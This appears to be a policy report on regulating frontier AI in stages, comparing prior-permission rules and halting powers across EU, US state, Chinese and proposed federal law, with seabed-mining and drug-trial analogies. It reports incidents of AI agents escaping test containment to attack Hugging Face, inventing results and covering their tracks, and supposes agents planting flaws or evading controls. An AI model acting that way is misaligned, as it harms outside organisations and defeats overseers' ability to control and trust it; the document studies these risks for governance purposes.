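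The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention and applies its own 1980 statute. Under that statute, an exploration licence allows surveys, research and test mining, and a recovery permit allows commercial extraction, as Mondaq's *Race To The Seabed* explains. The ocean agency NOAA has granted exploration licences but has never granted a recovery permit, according to Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*. Until January 2026 a company needed the licence before it could apply for the permit. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) lets companies apply for both at once, and a single environmental impact statement may cover both.

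Of the 24,441 comments NOAA received, 24,156 opposed the change or deep-sea mining itself, although most were copies of a few standard letters. Some critics argued that exploration exists largely to provide the baseline data for judging extraction. NOAA replied that researchers and companies had collected a lot of data since the 1980s, that applicants must submit what they have from earlier exploration, and that it could still require a second impact statement. This answer is reasonable for a company that has already explored its site for ten years, but less convincing for a newcomer, since NOAA also accepts a preliminary monitoring plan with the application.

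Even before this change, the statute favoured extraction. A valid licence entitles its holder to a recovery permit "if otherwise eligible", and NOAA says it has no discretion to refuse one to an eligible applicant. This is because exploration earns no income, and few companies would pay for it if the agency could arbitrarily deny them the permit afterwards. But a stronger promise to investors leaves the regulator less free to act on bad results. It might be better to promise the company that nobody else will get its site, without promising that mining will be allowed there.

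The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the day after NOAA published the rule. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, partly overlapping areas that two sister companies explore under ISA contracts, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). In November, the company said that NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application. The impact statement would come only after certification, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company nonetheless expected the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027, as Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports. If it succeeds, a corporate group will have explored under the ISA and obtained permission to mine from NOAA. The ISA can hardly enforce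 its stages when a company can take its exploration results to another regulator.

Seabed mining in American waters has raised a different problem. Before selling leases off American Samoa, officials assessed only the early work that the leases would authorise, such as data collection. In November a federal judge found that the fisheries service had "only considered the preliminary effects of the lease sale" and ignored what would follow, according to Williams (2026) in *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease*. The government held the sale three days later. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, according to Tomassoni (2026) in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. On 25 November the same judge reached the same conclusion about leases near the Mariana Islands but did not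 cancel that sale, according to Samoa News' *Judge rules Marianas seabed mining lease assessment violates Endangered Species Act*.

If officials assess each step of a mining project separately, almost every first step will seem harmless, and the company will have money and legal rights at stake by the time anyone considers the damaging step. But if officials must know the full effects of mining before they allow even a survey, they will need information that they can get only by permitting the activity. They could instead roughly assess the whole project at the start, permit only the survey, and remain free to refuse the rest.

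### Five stages for a frontier model

Heron's developer could follow a similar path, starting with smaller training runs and ending with general release.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller training run | How performance improves with computing power, and whether the training tasks reward cheating | Abilities that appear only in the full model |
| Contained test | What Heron can do with skilled testers and good tools | How it behaves when it does not suspect a test |
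| Limited internal use | Failures in long tasks with real files and passwords | Misuse by hostile outsiders |
| Restricted release | Uses nobody expected, and weaknesses that vetted customers find | What determined criminals will try |
| General release | Rare failures and effects on society | Harms that take years to appear |

Training smaller models with 1%, 3% and 10% of Heron's computing power would together add only 14% to the cost. Overall performance usually improves smoothly with computing power, so developers can forecast it fairly well, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. Suppose breaking into a network takes 20 steps, and the model must get every one right. A small model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1.2% of its attempts (0.8<sup>20</sup>). If Heron succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack in about 36%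 (0.95<sup>20</sup>).

The small model would have a better than even chance of failing all 50 attempts, and its developer might conclude that the danger was remote. Testers who scored each step separately would see the 80% success rate per step and expect a larger model to be dangerous. They can do this only for attacks whose steps they already know, so the full model still needs its own tests.

Internal use provides evidence that short tests miss, but it also carries risk. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a report on agents that AI companies use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a closed environment, inventing results or trying to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.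 These incidents show that a model can be harmful before customers get it, although we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

During restricted release, the developer might offer Heron to 20 security firms and then to 2,000 businesses, before general release through an interface. Because nobody can take back published weights, a regulator should treat publishing them as a separate decision that requires much stronger evidence, even if Heron has behaved well for a year behind an interface.

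### Evaluations that reached real organisations

A contained test is a small step only if the containment works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' underlying capabilities. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the company had not intended the agents to communicate with each other or use the internet, or the models to be released publicly.

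The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before anyone realised, and that they exposed some of the company's internal data. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had reached real organisations during evaluations. The newspaper describes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta as smaller.

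OpenAI learned what its models could do before any customer used them, so the test arguably served its purpose, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The ability to withdraw permission also proved less useful than it might seem. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, and it admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". But somebody has to notice those signs, and running so many agents at once made that more urgent. A test that began with ten agents and paused for a review would have resembled the staggered dosing that drug trials adopted after 2006.

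### Whether to exempt research and testing

A law that applied only to release would not have covered the July test. One reason to exempt research is that a developer that needs permission for every experiment will run fewer of them, so the regulator will know less. Requiring full safeguards during tests would also make the tests less useful, because the results would reflect the safeguards as well as the model.

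A blanket exemption for research treats it as harmless because its purpose is to learn, whereas medicines and crop regulators control research too. A drug company needs clearance before it gives the first volunteer a dose, and the European rules on genetically modified organisms also cover laboratories. The Antarctic convention came closer to a research exemption by allowing prospecting without authorisation, but that early work consisted of surveys and shallow drilling.

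A more sensible rule would let a developer test Heron without knowing how dangerous it is, provided the developer had adequate information about the containment. This avoids the circularity because engineers can examine much of a closed environment before the new model runs in it. They can check what it connects to, hire people to attack it, and time how long staff take to shut everything down. But an environment that contained the previous model may not contain one that is better at hacking, so there is reason to start with few copies and short runs, and to expand only after someone has read the records.

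The regulator would also need to hear about failures. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of new AI legislation, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. In American drug trials, a company must report within 15 days any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within 7 days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate after the July attack. According to The Indian Express, the company limited their inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth. A regulator deciding whether to allow a larger test would want a more detailed account of the rest of that period, especially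 the weeks when the agents were active and nobody had noticed.

Permitting an activity in stages need not require much paperwork. In medicines, a single application can cover several phases of research. An AI developer could similarly file one plan for a whole programme of tests and begin after 30 days unless the regulator objected. A university studying a two-year-old model that millions of people already use could be exempt, because its experiments would add very little risk.

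## What current AI law requires before development or release

No AI law in force in December 2026 would make Heron's developer file a test plan and then wait 30 days for objections. Most laws that cover frontier models apply around the time of release, and most let the developer go ahead without approval. They differ in which models they cover, what information the developer must have ready, who sees it, and what happens if it is missing.

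### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates some AI by what people use it for. A system is high-risk if it does a listed sensitive task, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is a safety component of certain products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, write technical documentation, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

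For most of the listed jobs, the provider carries out this check itself. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the European regime as relying on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products that already go through outside assessment. In these cases, a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, examines the evidence. In the biometric procedure, it can ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If the provider can't supply enough evidence, the notified body refuses the certificate and the provider may not sell the system.

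Heron would not be a high-risk system just because it is powerful, since it has no single use. If a company built a recruitment tool on Heron, the company would have to assess the tool, and Heron's developer would have to give the company documentation about the model. The assessment would cover errors and bias in hiring, but nobody would have to check whether Heron could break into a network.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were not ready. A regulator can hardly make companies wait for adequate information before anyone has settled how to measure it. Until the duties apply, however, companies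 may sell these systems without the checks.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has systemic risk. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities.

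A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing power in advance, the Commission may hear about Heron before training ends. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble calls for evaluations before the model first goes on the market, but no official has to accept the results.

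The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the Code, a signatory sets risk tiers in advance, usually defined by what a model can do, and decides whether each risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and the chance that its safeguards will fail. If tests placed Heron just below the tier at which a model gives novices substantial help with pathogens, the developer might have to treat it as having reached that tier. A poorly tested model should need a wider margin, so missing information can affect the decision even though the Code sets no separate threshold for how much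 must be known.

Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But the developer judges whether its model meets this safety condition, so two signatories could reach different answers about the same model. Signatories also promise to run lighter tests at points they choose during the model's life, for instance when training reaches a certain amount of computing power.

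The signatory explains its decision in a model report, which must give the reasons for proceeding, the evaluation results, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must send the report by the time of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and first sends an interim report with its main justification. Customers might therefore use Heron for three weeks before an official can read the complete evidence.

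### What the Commission can do if the evidence is missing

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to its source code. It can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk, it can also require measures to reduce that risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that released its model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

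Suppose Heron's developer releases the model in Europe without testing its biological abilities. The developer has probably broken the law from the first day and, with an annual turnover of €10 billion, could be fined up to €300 million. In practice, the Commission has to notice the gap, request the missing evidence and decide what to do while people are already using the model, even though one could argue that a law with such a penalty amounts to an information threshold.

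A developer can also avoid most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models by keeping Heron inside the company, because those duties mainly apply to models placed on the EU market. If the developer signs the Code, its promises still cover development and use, but one with no plan to sell the model has less reason to sign.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

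Every such developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Only a large developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. A start-up that trained Heron with investors' money would have to state which languages the model supports, but it could leave out whether anyone had tested the model's ability to help with pathogens.

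SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not prescribe any tests or set a maximum risk, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. If Heron's developer promises in its framework not to release the model before finishing trials with novices, California can enforce that self-imposed information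 threshold.

Heron's developer can also remove the threshold. SB 53 gives a large developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. Read literally, the law would allow Heron's developer to drop the promise one day, release the model the next and explain the change four weeks later. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law gives no official the power to block a release.

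The law covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials could learn about problems that customers would never see. But Heron's staff and software agents could work with the model for most of a quarter before the summary was due, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

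*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as easing the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. This could eventually make an information threshold easier to write, because officials would know which tests have been useful. In the meantime, SB 53 doesn't delay releases. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before allowing its deployment, and regard SB 53 as a first step.

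The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandated transparency as a starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a flexible standard of proof like the one for new medicines.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which would have barred model releases that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Under this safety condition, the state would have had to show that releasing Heron created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have struggled to do so without test results. The bill also required developers to prepare documents. The text introduced that March, published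 by the New York State Senate, required them to do this "before deploying" a model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original article with one based on California's law and removed the bar on risky releases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so none of its duties apply to a release in December 2026.

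The original bill covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's definition instead, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds the scope of the two laws largely identical. With this change, a developer can't avoid the law by finding a cheaper way to train the same model.

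The California and New York laws still differ in some ways. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each risk topic, while New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York also gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to its Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the department. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Other violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

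The new office might be able to use its rules to demand better reports, but the final Act doesn't require its approval before a release. Neither New York nor California forbids the release of a model because too little is known about it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute. A draft bill in Congress could weaken all three state laws. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the bill would pre-empt state rules on AI development for three years.

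### China's assessment before public launch

China comes closer to making a developer wait. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The provider of a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The provider assesses its own service and submits the results, with other documents, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there review the file, test the service and pass the application to the national office.

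In practice, a company can't lawfully open a new chatbot to the public until officials accept its filing, so submitting the papers is not enough. By March 2025 the national office had accepted filings for 346 services. A company can use a simpler registration if its app is built on a model that has already been through the process.

Officials look mainly for forbidden or harmful content. A 2024 specification, which a national standard later built on, lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, false information and privacy violations. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In the basic test, people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, so a developer cannot pass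 by making the model refuse everything.

These adequacy standards are unusually exact. Unlike an applicant under the Antarctic convention, a developer knows how many questions to ask and what score to reach. But the test would allow 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be workable for rude or inaccurate statements but would be far too many for instructions on making a pathogen.

The larger problem is that Heron could get a perfect score without anyone learning whether it can break into a hospital's network. To test that, testers would have to give it tools and a target. The Chinese rule strictly requires companies to have certain information, but that information covers few of the unusual dangers of frontier models.

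The Measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could train Heron and have agents use it internally for a year without this assessment.

### Voluntary measures in the United States

The United States had no federal law of this kind by December 2026. The federal government has instead asked developers to cooperate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that any new legislation would have to survive a presidential veto.

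President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find flaws in software. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could submit models to the government. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the developer of a "covered frontier model" gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day period.

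Models qualify for the designation based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The benchmark measures danger more directly than computing power does, but a developer can't tell from public documents whether Heron would qualify. A model that is poor at hacking but good at biology might not. The process also starts with a voluntary submission, so a developer can avoid the designation by not submitting Heron.

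The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Nothing in it keeps Heron off the market if officials haven't finished testing after 30 days, or even if they have found it dangerous. The review would still be useful, because it comes before restricted release and gives agencies time to fix weak systems. But the 30-day maximum may be too short to learn much about a model that behaves differently on tasks lasting weeks.

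Developers might feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* says participation could become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The government can also stop a model in other ways, such as the export controls that halted access to two Anthropic models that June, and a developer might submit Heron partly to avoid such measures.

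Outsiders cannot easily judge how the review works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the framework was ready, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The five developers named in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* had already agreed to submit models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later.

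On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is not legally enforceable. A board committee could hold Heron back until it had seen more tests, or it could accept the evidence it already had.

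### Which rules make the developer wait

The table shows the law as of December 2026. The two EU rows differ because the Act regulates high-risk systems by use and general-purpose models by capability.

| Regime | Trigger | What must exist beforehand | Who receives it | Must anyone approve? | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A listed sensitive use, or a safety role in certain products | Tests, technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Usually the provider keeps it; a notified body in some cases | Only where a notified body is involved | The provider may not sell the system |
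| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluations and a risk assessment; for Code signatories, also a model report and a decision that the risk is acceptable | The AI Office | No | The Commission can demand it, test the model, restrict it and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | A transparency report and, for large developers, a framework and risk summaries | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | No | Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
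| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | Largely the same, plus a disclosure statement | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Penalties, but no bar on release |
| China's Interim Measures | A public service that can influence opinion | A security assessment, test results and a filing | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes, in practice | The service may not open to the public |
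| US executive order | A classified hacking benchmark | Nothing unless the developer takes part; then up to 30 days' access | Federal agencies | No | The developer may release the model |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's board and auditor | No | No legal penalty |

Of these rules, China's filing system is the only one in force that bars public release until enough is known about a system, and the information it requires is mostly about content. It is also partly a safety condition, because a developer with complete and accurate test results still fails if too many answers are unacceptable. Europe's rules for notified bodies, which are independent assessors, will create another information requirement for a narrow group of systems. Providers of most other high-risk systems will need the information before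 they can lawfully sell them, but will decide for themselves whether it is good enough.

European and US rules for frontier models require documents, evaluations or access, but let the developer decide whether to proceed. Europe goes furthest, because it requires developers to evaluate their models and can restrict a model afterwards. California and New York mostly require developers to describe and follow their own procedures, so the amount of testing depends on what each developer has promised.

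None of these laws forbids training a model until enough is known about its risks. Europe's Code comes closest, but it binds only the companies that signed it, which promise to stop development if they judge the risk unacceptable. For internal use, SB 53 requires periodic summaries, and New York will require developers to explain how they manage the risk. If Heron's developer decided tomorrow to let 1,000 agents use the untested model on its own systems, it might have to report this later, but none of these laws would require it to get permission first.

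## Prior permission compared with a power to halt dangerous models

Few of the American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Most would allow the release and give the government power to stop the model later. Prior permission requires the developer to show enough about a model before releasing it, whereas a halting power requires the government to show enough about the model before stopping it.

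### An unclear trial under both rules

Suppose Heron's developer recruits 80 people with no training in biology and asks them to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a pathogen. Forty of them use Heron and forty use only a search engine. Eight people succeed with Heron and five without it, which gives success rates of 20% and 12.5%. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, but in groups this small the 95% margin of error is

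1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.125 × 0.875/40) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points. Heron may therefore give no help at all, or it may raise a novice's chance of success by up to 24 points, which would nearly triple it.

A regulator with the power to refuse permission can reply that it doesn't know enough yet. The developer must then pay for a better trial if it wants to launch Heron. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take more than 400 people in each group.

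Under a halting power, the developer can launch Heron on the planned date. The government, rather than the developer, now needs the larger trial and has to find the money, the volunteers and perhaps a version of Heron without safety filters, which only the developer can supply.

If 100 models had results like Heron's and ten were dangerous, prior permission would delay the 90 harmless ones, while a halting power would allow the ten dangerous ones to be released. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, says in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If so, the gap between the two rules will grow as models become harder to understand, because a permission rule will become stricter without anyone amending it and a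 halting power will become weaker.

A country can have both a prior permission rule and a halting power, as the Antarctic convention did. The halting power remains useful for dangers that nobody discovers until after release, but it does little about published weights because nobody can recall them.

### Release in return for taking part in tests

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, looks at first like prior permission. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and give the department whatever it needed for the evaluation, which could include training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would be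 fined at least $1 million a day.

But no official has to approve the system or find that the information about it is adequate. The department tests the system and gives the developer a formal report. As long as the developer has taken part and supplied the required documents, it may release Heron even if the report is unclear or concludes that Heron can teach a novice to make a pathogen.

The bill also leaves open whether the tests must finish before launch. The department could argue that a developer that launches during testing has stopped participating, and the developer could reply that it has supplied everything the department requested. The ban applies only to access outside the developer's custody, so agents could use Heron inside the company in the meantime.

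The bill is more convincing as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A broader draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has an evaluation programme and an "obligation to participate" under the same headings.

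Companion bills proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are much closer to an information threshold. They would restrict systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal safety and review process is working, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. The pause would end once the government had built the process, whether or not anyone had learned more about Heron. Heron's release would then depend on the standard the reviewers applied.

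### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains the most detailed halting power. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing, with the factual basis stated, that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover only particular users or purposes, so hospitals might keep access to Heron while other customers lost it.

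Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Heron's developer on 1 March. The order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before serving the order, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. Once served, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

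The provisional order ends after 45 days, on 15 April, or a week after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep Heron off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with the full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

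The developer can't challenge the order in court until the order is final, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can hear the case, and appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. The court may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that is fairly lenient toward the government on technical questions. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The penalty for violating the order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates it could go to prison for up to ten years.

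This is hard on a developer for the first few weeks. After that, a continued lack of information favors the developer over the government. If the Secretary halts Heron because of the unclear trial and six weeks of further tests are also inconclusive, the order lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Like the Antarctic convention, the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "adequate".

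The bill creates another source of evidence by having outside evaluators review the largest developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Evaluators generally judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An evaluator could decide that Heron fails this standard, but if the danger isn't imminent, section 8 gives the Secretary no power to stop the model.

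### How much must be known before a danger is imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the thresholds are again 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The bill doesn't say how likely the harm must be for the risk to be material. After Heron's trial, an official might put the chance that Heron greatly helps novices at 30%. If it does, the official might see a 2% chance that someone will use it to kill more than 50 people within a year. The overall chance is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170, which many people would call material when so many lives are at stake. The developer would answer that both numbers are guesses, and that a finding requires evidence that Heron can actually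 do what the official fears. If a court agreed with the developer, the trial could not support an order.

The timing is also unclear, because the definition requires the *risk* to be present or impending but doesn't specify when the harm must occur. Heron's agents, outside their developer's control, might put a subtle flaw into software that hospitals install, about two years before an attack exploits it. The risk would exist as soon as the flaw was in place. If a court also required the harm to be close, the Secretary would have to wait until thousands of hospitals had the software, and halting Heron then would not remove the flaw.

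The word "imminent" also appears in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which lets the government act when hazardous waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In Meghrig v. KFC Western (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now but its effects may come later. On that reading, the Secretary could halt Heron over the hospital software. Uncertain dangers would still be harder to act on, because the FRONTIER Act covers only what "presents" a danger, while the waste law covers what "may present" one. Changing "presents" to "may present" in section 8 would make an order based on the unclear trial much easier to defend.

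Some harms would fall outside the power however a court interpreted "imminent". If Heron's agents carried out 1,000 separate cyberattacks that each killed ten people, 10,000 people would die without any one incident passing the limit of 50. The Secretary could also rarely use the power over development to stop a training run merely because the finished model might be dangerous, since a half-trained model seldom puts anyone in immediate danger unless it can escape or its developer is already using it.

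A strict test does have advantages, because a halt can cut off millions of customers, including some who need the model for urgent work, and a vague power would let a government punish a company it disliked. Anthropic had some reason to worry about such punishment, since CNA notes that the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026.

A statute could instead allow a short halt on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for a long one. For example, it could permit a single 45-day halt when test results are unclear, provided the order specifies a test for the developer to run. If Heron is worth $10 billion a year, the halt would cost about $1.2 billion. With an expected harm of $50 billion, as in the earlier calculation, the delay would be worthwhile if the test caught at least about 2.5% of dangerous models. Forty-five days is long enough for many hacking tests,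 but probably not for a large laboratory trial with novices.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiations

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 also requires a foreseeable, imminent risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage, but the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to order the halt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA.

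Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron's developer has to stop while it argues its case. Under Anthropic's draft, Heron would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled. The ruling could come quickly, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is clear. But if the only evidence were the trial's unclear results, a judge would probably refuse to issue one.

The company argues that the government needs a power to stop dangerous models and rules for using that power. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", alongside mandatory testing and independent evaluation. In June the company had called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic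 to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A judge who doesn't answer to the President is better placed to run such a process than a member of the cabinet, though the judge will know less about AI and will depend on the department's evidence.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The reported terms support him. The government would need a judge's agreement before it could stop anything, and the draft's list of dangers leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the FRONTIER Act covers.

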